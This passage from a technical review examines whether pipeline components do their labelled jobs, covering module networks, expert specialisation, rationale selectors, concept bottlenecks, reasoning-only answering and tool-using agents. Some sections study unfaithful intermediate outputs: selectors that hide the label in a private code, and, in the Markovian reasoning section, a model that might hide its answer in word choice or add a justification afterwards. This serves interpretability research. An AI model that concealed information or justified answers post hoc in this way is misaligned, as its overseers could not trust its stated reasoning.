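LayerNorm only rescales the numbers. Suppose the find module is useless and gives every box a probability of 0.5. The sum still includes every box's features at half weight, and a trained network may be able to count the dogs from that. The features may also indicate what to count, because LXMERT, the model that produces them, processes the boxes and the sentence together. So Layer-count has direct access to most of the original input.

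*Sum-count* adds the probabilities, $\sum_i p_i$. It has no parameters and no access to the features, so training can only correct a low count by raising some of the probabilities, which means changing the earlier modules. The method is crude because it counts two overlapping boxes around one dog as two dogs, and twenty boxes at 5% each as one object.

*Graph-count* corrects for both problems with fewer than 300 parameters. It learns to merge overlapping boxes and discount those with low probabilities. It doesn't receive the visual features either.

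### Scoring the modules

Module-wise faithfulness compares each module's output with human labels. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should have selected. A module selects a box by giving it a probability above 0.5. A selected box matches a drawn one if the area they share is more than half of the area they cover together. Precision $P$ is the fraction of selected boxes that match, and recall $R$ is the fraction of drawn boxes that the module found. The $F_1$ score, $2PR/(P+R)$, is high only when both are high. Even ideal modules would score 0.89, because the detector sometimes proposes no suitable box.

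| Network | Accuracy (%) | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-count | 71.2 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Sum-count | 68.4 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Graph-count | 69.6 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Graph-count, decontextualised words | 67.3 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Graph-count, pretraining | 69.6 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Graph-count, both | 68.7 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Ceiling | – | 1 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

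The most accurate network had the least faithful modules. In one example with Layer-count, find gave meaningless probabilities to most boxes, yet count still output the correct number, three. Sum-count, which has no parameters, and Graph-count, which can learn, have the same $F_1$. That suggests the problem with Layer-count is its access to the features more than its ability to learn.

Layer-count and Graph-count are almost level on precision and recall, yet their $F_1$ scores are far apart because Subramanian and colleagues computed all three scores for each example and then averaged them. A network could have precision 0.75 and recall 0.03 on one example, and the reverse on the next. It would average 0.39 on both measures, but its $F_1$ would be about 0.06 each time, whereas a network that scored 0.39 on both measures every time would have an $F_1$ of 0.39. Layer-count's modules seem closer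 to the first case, selecting far too many boxes on some examples and too few on others.

Pooling the boxes from all the examples supports this. Only 6.9% of the boxes that modules selected under Layer-count were correct, against 20% under Graph-count. The pooled figure gives more weight to examples with many wrong boxes, while the average weights every example equally.

The size of the gap depends on the scoring method. If each use of a module in each image counts separately, overall $F_1$ differs little, at 0.39 for Layer-count and 0.43 for Graph-count, but the gap for find alone is still wide, at 0.21 against 0.36. Strict matching also lowers every score. When Subramanian and colleagues stopped penalising selected boxes that partly overlapped a correct one, the best network's score rose from 0.47 to 0.62 and Layer-count's from 0.11 to 0.25.

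Some of the errors come from poor visual recognition. The score for find[dogs] averaged 0.71, but the score for safety pins was 0.05, and no choice of counting module will enable the network to recognize safety pins. Faithfulness scores also measure whether a module's output is correct, not whether later modules rely on it, so they can't show whether Layer-count has absorbed find's role or find's probabilities contain a hidden code.

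### A leak through the words

A find module can also do the filter module's work, as when the find module for dogs selected only the black ones. Modern language models represent each word by a vector that depends on the words around it, so the vector for "car" in "red car" carries some information about "red". The module find[car] can use that information to select only the red cars.

Subramanian and colleagues blocked this leak by computing each module's input from its own words, with the rest of the sentence blanked out, and call the results decontextualised representations. With Graph-count, recall rose from 0.39 to 0.51 while precision fell from 0.37 to 0.29, which is consistent with find having returned too few objects. In one picture, find[llamas] had selected no llamas, presumably because it was searching for llamas that were eating. With the other words hidden, it selected them. Removing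 context lowered overall accuracy by 2.3 points, since context is often useful.

Pretraining raised $F_1$ from 0.28 to 0.36 without changing accuracy. Before the main training, the network was trained on simple questions such as "Are there any red cars?" from GQA, another visual dataset, whose images come with labelled objects. An extra loss trained the find and filter modules to select the correct boxes. That supervision stopped before training on NLVR2 began, but part of its effect lasted through the main training.

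Berlot-Attwell (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic VQA*, a review of visual question answering, calls modules that do two jobs "hybrid operations" and describes the drawbacks of the remedies. Limiting a module's capacity restricts what the system can learn later, and supervising the module requires more labels. One system in the review, the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, goes further and fixes most operations by hand. This guarantees that those operations match their names, but the system cannot learn new ones. The review also describes a more encouraging case, a module network adapted to outline objects in images. Its modules mostly performed their intended roles, although one ended up only preparing the input for others.

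### The same problem in text

Subramanian and colleagues ran similar experiments on DROP, a set of questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a passage. Here find spreads probability over the words of the passage. On 215 labelled questions, they measured each module's error as

$$I = -\sum_{i} \log \big(\text{total probability on the words of correct span } i\big)$$

A lower error is better. One correct span with half the probability gives an error of 0.69, and two with a tenth each give 4.6. Because the error grows with the number of spans, it doesn't convert directly into a percentage.

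| Text network | Task $F_1$ | Faithfulness error |
|---|---|---|
| No program labels, with extract-answer | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| No program labels, without extract-answer | 60.8 | 6.9 |
| Program labels, no supervision of module outputs | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| Program labels, supervised module outputs | 65.7 | 6.5 |

The extract-answer module predicts an answer directly from the passage and the question, bypassing the entire program. It helps when the available modules can't express a question. But whenever the parser selects it, the other modules get no training, and the shared text encoder learns to do the reasoning internally. Removing the extract-answer module lowered the error from 9.5 to 6.9 but reduced task performance by 2.7 points.

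Program labels for 4,000 training questions did not make the modules faithful. The network that had these labels but no supervision of module outputs had the highest error in the table. Supervising the outputs lowered the error from 11.2 to 6.5 and slightly improved the answers. Simple rules extracted the output labels from the text, and these labels covered only the modules that look up numbers and dates. The error of the ordinary find module, which they did not cover, also fell, from 13.7 to 7.6. When one module's output is right, the modules that feed it apparently get a more useful training signal.

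Missing modules also cause problems. To find the longest touchdown, a program should find all the touchdowns and then take the maximum. If the network has no module for the maximum, the find module has to pick out the longest one itself. A version without sorting and comparison modules had an error of 8.4. Subramanian and colleagues call this a deterioration, and it is worse than the supervised network's 6.5, but it is better than the unsupervised network's 11.2.

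### Do faithful modules generalise better?

On images, Subramanian and colleagues found that the least faithful network tended to do best on new combinations of modules, although one might expect modules that do their own jobs to work better there. They tested networks on programs longer than any in training, programs with more filters, and programs that combined two kinds of module that had never appeared together.

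On text the result was the opposite. A network trained on questions about maximum and greater-than, and tested on minimum and less-than, scored 32.3 without supervision of its module outputs and 78.3 with it. The supervision also taught the network to locate numbers and dates, which these questions need, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of faithfulness from the effect of that skill.

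In a test that Berlot-Attwell reviews, one module network failed on new combinations of familiar operations even when given the correct programs. A second design was nearly perfect on most of them, although every module received the image features directly. So direct access to image features doesn't have to hurt generalisation, and good results on new questions are weak evidence that modules are performing their assigned functions.

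### Specialisation in artificial tasks

With photographs it is often unclear what the ideal division of labour would be. Artificial tasks avoid this problem. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, generated data from a known set of rules. In the simplest version, each example consists of two numbers and a label $c$ saying which rule applies, and the right answer is

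$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2$$

A network with as many modules as rules computes $\sum_m p_m y_m$, where $y_m$ is the output of module $m$ and $p_m$ is its weight. Ideally, each module would handle one rule. Because the modules run in parallel, work can shift from one module to another rather than between successive stages of a pipeline.

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models with between 2 and 32 rules. Networks with the ideal assignment built in won most of the comparisons, but those that had to learn the assignment from the final loss did not find it. Some modules went unused while others covered several rules, and this got worse as the number of rules grew. Letting only the rule label determine the weights helped slightly.

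This result is stronger in one way than the one from the toy pipeline, where all the perfect settings had the same loss. Here the specialised solution was available and gave better answers, particularly with many rules, but training still did not find it. With few rules, specialisation made little difference to performance.

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2023) worked out the mathematics for linear networks in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*. Suppose there are eight objects, each described by three features: large or small, square or circle, red or blue. The network receives these features and a separate identity signal for each object. It has to output some of the features, along with a response unique to the object. It can get an object's colour from the colour input, which works for any object, or memorise the colour that goes with each identity, which works only for the objects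 it has memorised.

A network with no modules uses both. For $n$ features and $k$ copies of the identity input at strength $r$, training from small weights on all the objects gives the feature input the share

$$\frac{2^n}{2^n + k r^2}$$

of the work. With three features and one identity input at strength 1, this is 8/9, and the remaining 1/9 comes from memorised identities. Jarvis and colleagues prove that such a network can never learn the clean solution. That is correct, but their definition of clean is exact, and in this example the network gets most of the way there.

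The clean solution appears only when one module receives just the features and has to output just the features. If both modules see both kinds of input, the problem remains even when the outputs are split between them. The features-only module can learn its whole task from three suitable objects, and four random objects are enough 91% of the time, whereas learning the full task requires all eight.

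In a test with images, a network was given three handwritten digits side by side and had to output each digit and the whole number, which was one of 1,000 labels. When both tasks shared hidden layers, the network identified individual digits much less accurately on new images. With separate layers for each task, its error on the digits was close to zero. But the designers had chosen the right way to separate the layers beforehand, and the theory doesn't explain how a network would learn to do this.

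Sparse connections between modules are not enough to make them specialise either. *Dynamics of Specialization in Neural Modules under Resource Constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2024) describes a network of two small modules, each given its own handwritten digit. The correct answer was one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. Each module could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit. With 25 neurons in each module and about a tenth of the possible connections between them, the modules specialised only weakly. Specialisation rose sharply only when very few connections were left.

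Their other results resemble the comparison of counting modules. Giving each module a separate input strongly encouraged specialisation. When both modules saw both digits, they specialised mainly if each was too small to recognise both. Correlation between the digits discouraged specialisation, since one digit then helped predict the other. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* similarly reports that networks trained to remember two independent items divided the work between two groups of neurons only when training penalised the information the groups shared.

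### Visual programs

In more recent systems, a language model writes the program, which calls large pretrained vision models. *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun, 2023) tested one of these systems, ViperGPT, with different sets of modules. One of its modules is BLIP-2, a general model that can answer questions about images by itself. With BLIP-2 as the only module, ViperGPT kept 95% of its performance on questions with free-form answers, taking the better of two prompts for each benchmark. Without BLIP-2, it kept 84%.

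Nobody had trained these modules together, so the result shows how much they overlap before joint training, not absorption through training. A general question-answering model can already do much of what the designer assigned to a detector or a property checker, and training on the final answer would do little to reduce this overlap.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, did train vision models inside such programs, using only the final labels. A typical program locates an object, cuts out that part of the picture, asks a question about it and combines the answers by a fixed logical rule. To let gradients through, they replace each hard choice with probabilities. For "Is there either a laptop or a chair that is made of plastic?", the probability of "yes" is

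$$1 - (1 - p_{\text{laptop}})(1 - p_{\text{chair}})$$

Like Sum-count, the rule has no parameters and does not take the image as input. Accuracy rose from 51.0% to 54.7% on GQA and from 73.6% to 81.2% on NLVR2. Wan and colleagues also inspected 100 examples from each dataset by hand and found that errors by the vision models had fallen by 6 and 7 percentage points. In the plastic example, the model's probability that the laptop was plastic rose from 0.30 to 0.99, and the correct final answer was "yes".

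This is good evidence that end-task training can improve upstream components when the final step can't perform their function. It doesn't establish module-wise faithfulness, because the inspection sorted errors by cause and did not score every intermediate output. The logical rule also allows more than one way to reach the right answer. If only the chair is plastic, raising the laptop's probability produces the right answer just as well. And when Wan and colleagues scrambled half of the training programs, accuracy on GQA still rose to 53.6%. This is a sign of robustness, as they say, but it also means that a better final score doesn't prove that the modules learned from the right steps.

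*Visually Interpretable Subtask Reasoning for Visual Question Answering* (2025) reports that, for a different visual system, the steps and intermediate results were all correct for 85.2% of the questions the system answered correctly. In one of the exceptions, the system located only one of the two buses in a scene but still gave the right answer.

### Experts in language models

Many large language models use another kind of module, called an expert. In these *mixture-of-experts* models, a router sends each token to a few of many small expert networks. Designers don't assign roles to the experts, so the experts may or may not develop distinct ones.

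Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, tried to encourage this in an image classifier. They divided a layer into groups of neurons and let only the most active group pass on its output. The training loss was

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\Big[\tfrac{1}{B}\sum_{i} H(q(x_i)) - H(\bar q)\Big]$$

Here $q(x_i)$ describes how activity for image $i$ is divided among the groups, $\bar q$ is its average over a batch of $B$ images, and the entropy $H$ is high when the division is even. The first term in the brackets encourages activity for each image to concentrate in one group, and the second keeps all the groups in use. Groups came to respond most strongly to related classes, such as dogs or vehicles, but accuracy was about one percentage point lower.

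In a comparison run, all the groups stayed active during training and competed only through the loss. They developed similar preferences but still depended on one another, so they did not work well alone. For example, a module can respond mostly to dogs but still need other modules to handle them. *EMO* (2026) applies comparable pressure to language models by making all tokens in a document share one pool of experts, aiming to make a pool usable on its own.

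Without such pressure, clear divisions seem rare. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, studied Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters. They chose six families of 16 experts by the text the router sent them, and wrote down each family's supposed job before testing it. They switched the families off one at a time. A family passed if switching it off damaged its own area clearly more than removing random experts did, and at least three times as much as it damaged any other area.

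Only the Arabic family of experts passed the stricter statistical rule. Removing these experts raised the model's perplexity on Arabic text, a measure of how poorly it predicts each token, from 8.2 to 49, and affected other languages much less. The mathematics experts looked specialised by one measure, but removing them also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Removing the code experts made code harder for the model to predict but did not change its score on 60 programming problems. Other experts may have compensated, although 60 problems are too few to rule out a small loss.

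## Pipelines whose final component sees only the intermediate output

If a downstream component absorbs upstream work through a direct route, the obvious remedy is to close that route. In the three-number pipeline, this means fixing $c$ at zero. The output is then $abx$, which depends on $x$ only through the upstream component.

Every setting with $ab = 1$ is still perfect, including $a = b = -1$. In that case the intermediate output $z$ is the input with its sign reversed, and the downstream component reverses it back. An engineer who read $z$ as a copy of the input would get the sign wrong every time, even though the final answers were all correct.

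When the final component receives only the intermediate output, two inputs that produce the same intermediate output must get the same answer. The answer therefore depends on the intermediate output, but that output need not have the meaning its label suggests. The upstream component still receives the whole input, so it can compute the answer and encode it in any form that the downstream component learns to decode.

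### Selecting words

In *selective rationalisation*, a selector marks a few words of a text, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced the design in 2016. The training loss combines the predictor's error with a penalty for long or scattered selections. The marked words are supposed to show a person why the text received its label.

Suppose the task is to separate positive from negative beer reviews. There are 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, and each contains at least one full stop and one comma. The selector reads the whole review and can judge it correctly 90% of the time. It marks a full stop if it judges the review positive and a comma if it judges it negative:

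| | Selector marks a full stop | Selector marks a comma |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive reviews** | 450 | 50 |
| **Negative reviews** | 50 | 450 |

The selector passes only a full stop to the predictor for 500 reviews, 450 of which are positive. The predictor learns to answer "positive" to a full stop and "negative" to a comma, and the two components together are right 90% of the time. Every review contains a full stop, so all the predictor's information about the beer comes from the selector's choice of what to pass on.

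Training can easily favour this code over meaningful words. The code needs only one mark, which keeps the length penalty low, and it preserves the selector's full prediction, whereas a short phrase might lose part of it. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this for inputs that fully determine the label. If there are at least as many features (words or pixels) as classes, and the penalty rises with the number of features selected, the best-scoring solution selects at most one feature.

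The code can start by accident. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a selector may happen to pick a meaningless pattern slightly more often in positive texts. Once the predictor uses that clue, training rewards the selector for picking the pattern in positive texts even more often.

### Signs of a code in trained systems

Jethani and colleagues trained an existing method, L2X, to select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit. Its predictor still identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw every pixel. The brightness of one pixel can't identify a digit that reliably, so L2X must have encoded the digit in the position of the pixel it selected.

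They then trained a separate evaluator on random selections that included each pixel with probability one half. Because the selections were random, they could not encode a message, so the evaluator could learn only from the visible pixels themselves.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor (%) | Accuracy with the separate evaluator (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
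| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

The first three methods train the selector and predictor together. REAL-X, the proposed remedy, trains its predictor on random selections. The 11.4% figure probably overstates the contrast a little, because an evaluator trained on about half the pixels at a time was almost never given a single pixel alone. Retraining the evaluator on the selections would solve that problem, but the evaluator could then learn the code.

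The evidence for text is less direct. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) trained the original design to judge descriptions of a beer's appearance. Its selector tended to pick colour words such as "yellow", which they took as a sign that it had assigned some colours to positive reviews and others to negative ones. Accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% from the full text, so the apparent code worked poorly on new reviews.

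Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, trained a new classifier on the positions that a selector had marked, without the words. For the original design, this classifier predicted the system's decision 69% of the time on film reviews, where chance is 50%, and 41% of the time on news articles in four categories, where chance is 25%. As they point out, this doesn't prove that the predictor uses the positions. The positions might correlate with the decision for another reason, for example if enthusiastic reviewers put their verdict in a different place from other reviewers.

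FRESH, one of the systems tested, trains the selector before the predictor, so the selector gets no reward for helping the predictor. The positions the selector marked still predicted 54% of decisions on film reviews and 35% on news, so separate training seems to weaken the signal without removing it.

A selector can also control the answer without any code. In an example from Jacovi and Goldberg, an invented review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but disappointingly short. A selector could classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran" and then pass on only "disappointed". The predictor would also classify it as negative, and a person checking the system for bias would see a sensible reason.

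### Preventing the code

Yu and colleagues added a third network that tries to classify the text from the words the selector left out. If $L_p$ is the predictor's loss and $L_c$ is the third network's loss, the selector pays a penalty of

$$\max(L_p - L_c + h,\ 0)$$

The penalty disappears only when the leftover words are worse for classification than the selected ones by a margin $h$. In the punctuation example, almost the entire review is left over, so the third network classifies accurately and the selector incurs the penalty.

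Adding the third network to training made the biggest difference for a selector that classified the full text before choosing words. On short reviews, it lowered the predictor's accuracy only from 87.0% to 85.3%, but lowered the accuracy of a classifier using only the leftover words from 85.8% to 73.6%. On longer reviews covering several aspects of a beer, the share of selected words that came from sentences about appearance rose from 68.4% to 85.7%, and accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. The penalty forces the selector to include informative words, but the predictor could still respond to a comma selected along with them.

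REAL-X keeps the predictor from learning patterns in the selector's choices. When Jethani and colleagues asked two radiologists to rank four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays, REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best had 2.29. But *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports a test that shows a limit of REAL-X's separate evaluator. The test built selections from the predicted label and the words statistically associated with it, without regard to how the model had reached its prediction. With ten words per film review, the evaluator scored 83.7%, which did not reveal that the selections were a code. An independent predictor can expose a code based on punctuation, but it cannot expose a selector that bases its decision on "Iran" and sends the predictor "disappointed" instead.

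Liu and colleagues instead train an attacker to find selections that make the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor treats full stops as positive, the attacker can fool it by selecting a full stop from a negative review. The predictor then learns to assign equal probability to positive and negative on the attacker's selections. On beer reviews, agreement with human-marked words improved over the original design in all nine comparisons. The largest gain in $F_1$ was from 48.8 to 57.8, and accuracy in that case rose from 79.7% to 82.8%.

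In Liu and colleagues' motivating experiment, a predictor trained on a random tenth of each review reached about 95% accuracy on those training reviews, while a classifier trained on full reviews got only about 58% from the same fragments. They attribute the predictor's accuracy to correlations created by the selection. But the predictor did not generalise well to new reviews, so it may just have memorised its training examples.

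Jacovi and Goldberg propose no longer limiting the predictor to the selected words. In their *predict-select-verify* scheme, the predictor decides from the full text, a selector finds words supporting that decision, and a check confirms that those words alone lead to the same decision. This preserves the original accuracy. The selected words serve only as evidence for a decision already made, which is a more modest role but one they can fill.

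### Named concepts and soft scores

A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts concepts that people have named, then predicts the final label from them. For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might include "black wings" and the label would be the species. Training usually scores both the concepts, against human annotations, and the final label. A person can *intervene* by correcting a concept and letting the model predict the label again.

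Many of these models pass on *soft* scores, such as a 3% probability of black wings, instead of *hard* yes-or-no values. *Leakage* occurs when the scores carry information that the concepts don't contain.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated this with concepts that should have been useless. The task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. The only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", which were always false because the data contained no 4s or 5s. A predictor using them should have been right 50% of the time, but with soft scores it was right 69% of the time.

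The concept network's scores were all supposed to be zero, but a digit that looks more like a 5 might get 0.04 where another gets 0.01. These small differences depend on the digit's shape, and the label predictor learned to use them. Concept training had finished before the odd-or-even task began, so it never rewarded the concept network for encoding the answer. A downstream component can therefore learn to use information that the upstream component was not trained to pass on.

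Joint training can make leakage almost complete. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label was positive if at least two of three independent yes-or-no facts were true, but the model had concepts for only two of them. The measure was AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Given the true values of the two concepts, half the positive examples have both true and half have one true. Half the negative examples have one true and half have none. A positive and a negative example therefore tie a quarter of the time, so the best possible AUC is

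$$1 - \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.875$$

The jointly trained model reached 0.999, and its two soft scores also carried the third fact. Adding a spare, unlabelled score for the missing concept didn't stop this. In a separate test, training the concept representations to be uncorrelated didn't stop it either.

### Measuring leakage

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that soft concepts $\hat c$ add about the label $y$ once the hard concepts $c$ are known:

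$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

$H$ is the remaining uncertainty. In the three-fact example, the two hard concepts determine the label half the time and leave both labels equally likely the other half, so $H(y \mid c)$ is 0.5 bits. If the soft scores remove all that uncertainty, leakage is 0.5 bits. With many continuous scores, these quantities can only be estimated.

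*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two simpler tests. The first scrambles the concept labels, so a model that relies on their meaning should perform at chance. Hard-concept models did so on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs. A *label-free* model, which gets its concepts without human annotation, remained almost as accurate as before. The second test replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones, which should help a model that uses their meaning. It helped the hard-concept models, but the label-free model's accuracy fell sharply.

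### What a stricter bottleneck costs

Using hard (yes-or-no) concepts removes the small differences between scores. Training the label predictor separately on the true concept labels keeps it from learning to exploit the soft scores. Neither precaution is a complete solution. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a good deal about handwritten digits. Ten such concepts can distinguish up to 1,024 groups of images.

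The stricter designs also lose accuracy when the concepts don't determine the label. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) compares two models that identify bird species. The separately trained model used only 22 concepts and was right 47.6% of the time. The other used the same concepts plus 500 unlabelled numbers and was right 73.3% of the time.

Those 500 numbers are a side channel, which gives information a direct route to the final component. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, had identified an insufficient set of concepts as one cause of the accuracy gap and included such a side channel among their remedies. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) objects that side channels sacrifice interpretability and the ability to intervene.

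Espinosa Zarlenga shows that interventions can remain effective. The 73.3% model was trained with an extra loss, computed on its answer after all its predicted concepts were replaced with the true ones. Correcting its concepts at test time then improved its predictions, whereas corrections had little effect on some leaky models trained without this loss. On average, 4.31 of the model's five most heavily weighted inputs for each species were also among the top five in the separately trained model. Without the extra loss, the average was 2.01.

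This is good evidence that a model can rely on named concepts while a direct route remains open. But most of the 26-point gain presumably comes from the unlabelled numbers, and a person looking at the concepts can't tell what those numbers contribute. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that incomplete concepts couldn't fully explain any accurate model. That seems right, so the choice is between a less accurate model and one that the concepts only partly explain.

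### Answering from the reasoning alone

Deleting the question turns a language model's written reasoning into a bottleneck. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, have a model read a question and write a limited amount of reasoning. The same model must then predict the answer from that reasoning without the question. They call this *Markovian* training because the next output depends only on the current state, here the reasoning. The reward is

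$$R = \ln \pi_\theta(\text{answer} \mid \text{reasoning}) - \ln \pi'(\text{answer} \mid \text{reasoning}')$$

The first term is the log-probability of the correct answer given the trained model's reasoning. The second is the log-probability that the untrained model assigns to the correct answer given its own reasoning. A comparison model was trained the same way but could still see the question when answering.

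The experiments tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on five tasks. Parts of the reasoning were also deleted, replaced or cut off to measure reliance on it. The last column of the table shows how many more percentage points of accuracy the reasoning-only model lost than the comparison model.

| Task | Before training (%) | Question visible (%) | Reasoning only (%) | Extra loss from damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
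| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.6 | 63.3 | 57.1 | 5.3 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1 | 78.6 | 79.9 | 25.0 |
| Sums of fifteen numbers | 1.0 | 97.0 | 98.0 | −1.5 |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 21.4 | 68.7 | 55.5 | 4.4 |
| Short arithmetic problems (SVAMP) | 18.0 | 43.3 | 42.3 | 11.2 |

Removing the question lowered scores only slightly on three of the tasks, but by 6 points on school mathematics and 13 on the exam questions. The comparison model could often recover from damaged reasoning on science questions, presumably by going back to the question, but it could not recover on the sums, even though it could see the question there too. This fits Korbak and colleagues' distinction between tasks that require written reasoning and tasks on which a model merely tends to produce it.

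A model that answers without seeing the question is bound to do worse when its reasoning is damaged, so the last column mainly confirms that the model can't bypass the reasoning. It doesn't show what the reasoning contains. The model might solve the problem while reading the question and then write the answer with a plausible justification, or hide the answer in its choice of words.

Viteri and colleagues discourage private codes by penalising reasoning to which the original model would have assigned low probability. They also gave the reasoning on school mathematics to other models, including the much older and weaker GPT-2. As training progressed, these models also assigned higher probability to the correct answers. This is decent evidence against a sophisticated hidden message, which GPT-2 is unlikely to decode, but not against a plainly stated answer with a justification added afterwards,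 which GPT-2 could also use.

On the sums, at least, the content of the reasoning changed in the desired way. Before training, the model listed the numbers and gave a wrong total. Afterwards, it added them one at a time and wrote each partial sum. Viteri and colleagues claim only that the reasoning is sufficient for the answer, and leave open whether it matches the model's internal computation.

### Handing a program to a solver

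A downstream component that doesn't learn can't learn a private code. In *Logic-LM* (2023), a language model translates a logic problem into a symbolic language, and a deterministic solver then solves it by fixed rules. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) describes a similar two-stage method, Faithful Chain-of-Thought. Some agent systems apply the same principle by executing a plan exactly as written.

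The solver has the same role as Sum-count in the module networks. It can't use the original question to correct a wrong translation. The answer follows from the program, which anyone can confirm by running the program again. *Logic-LM* therefore describes its reasoning as faithful as long as the translation is correct.

However, the language model still sees the question and can do the solver's work. Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and sells 5 pencils. The intended program is `3 * 12 - 5`, which the solver evaluates to 31. A model that has already computed the answer could write just `31` as its program, and the solver would return the same result. Training on final answers alone would reward both programs equally.

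Names in a program can also mislead. A program might set `boxes = 12` and `pencils_per_box = 3`, then compute `boxes * pencils_per_box - 5`. The solver still returns 31 because the names don't affect the calculation, but a person who read the program to learn how many boxes the shop had would get the wrong number.

A component that runs after the solver can also bypass its result. *Logic-LM* uses either fixed rules or a language model to translate the solver's result into ordinary language. Fixed rules leave the result unchanged, but a language model could alter it. If that model also received the original question, it could answer the question itself.

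## Tool-using agents and whether the tool call matters to the answer

A language model with a search engine or a calculator writes a request, a fixed program carries it out, and the model reads the result and answers. The question stays in the model's context throughout, so the model can answer it without using the result.

In a tool-using agent, the intermediate output is the tool's result. A single network writes both the tool request and the answer, and the tool itself does not learn. Absorption here means that the network uses the question, the image or its memory for information the tool result was supposed to supply. It may then stop calling the tool, which is visible in a log, or keep calling it without needing the result. A reward based only on the final answer is the same in both cases.

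### Splitting a tool's effect into gains and harms

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, studied crop-and-zoom, a tool that returns an enlarged view of one rectangle of a picture. They tested each checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from some point in training, twice on the same questions. In one test the model had no tool. In the other, the prompt described the tool and the model could call it. The gap between the two accuracies is

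$$G = A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}$$

This is a net figure, because offering a tool can rescue some answers and spoil others. Ma and colleagues split it according to what happens to each question:

| | The model calls the tool | The model does not call it |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong without the tool, right with it on offer** | Call gain | Schema gain |
| **Right without the tool, wrong with it on offer** | Call harm | Schema harm |

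A tool's schema is its description in the prompt. The schema can change an answer even if the model never calls the tool, for instance by distracting the model.

Let $F$ be the questions the model fails without the tool and $S$ those it gets right. Let $c$ mean that it calls the tool when it can, and let ✓ and ✗ mean a right or wrong answer with the tool on offer. Then

$$\begin{aligned} G ={}& P(F)\,P(c \mid F)\,P(✓ \mid c, F) + P(F)\,P(\neg c \mid F)\,P(✓ \mid \neg c, F) \\ &- P(S)\,P(c \mid S)\,P(✗ \mid c, S) - P(S)\,P(\neg c \mid S)\,P(✗ \mid \neg c, S) \end{aligned}$$

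The terms are, in order, call gain, schema gain, call harm and schema harm. The identity holds because accuracy without the tool is $P(S)$, and subtracting it from accuracy with the tool leaves the share of questions answered correctly only with the tool minus the share answered correctly only without it.

The counts in the next table are invented. They describe one model on 1,000 questions, early and late in training.

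| Invented counts | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the tool | 600 | 700 |
| Call gain | 60 (from 150 calls) | 40 (from 100 calls) |
| Schema gain | 20 | 5 |
| Call harm | 30 (from 300 calls) | 8 (from 350 calls) |
| Schema harm | 15 | 2 |
| Right with the tool on offer | 635 | 735 |
| Gap $G$ | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |

Early in training, the model fails 40% of questions without the tool, calls the tool on 37.5% of those, and gets 40% of those calls right, so call gain is $0.4 \times 0.375 \times 0.4 = 0.06$. Accuracy with the tool then rises by ten points because the model becomes more accurate without the tool and better at avoiding errors caused by it. This rise could be mistaken for the model learning to use its tool, but the tool corrects fewer failures than before, and a call on a question the model would otherwise fail is no more likely to succeed.

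### What training changed in two vision models

Ma and colleagues used GRPO to train two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) and Qwen3-VL (8 billion). Only Qwen3-VL had earlier training on crop-and-zoom. The 14,745 training questions were mostly about high-resolution images, and the reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They tested both models on six benchmarks that measure the perception of fine detail.

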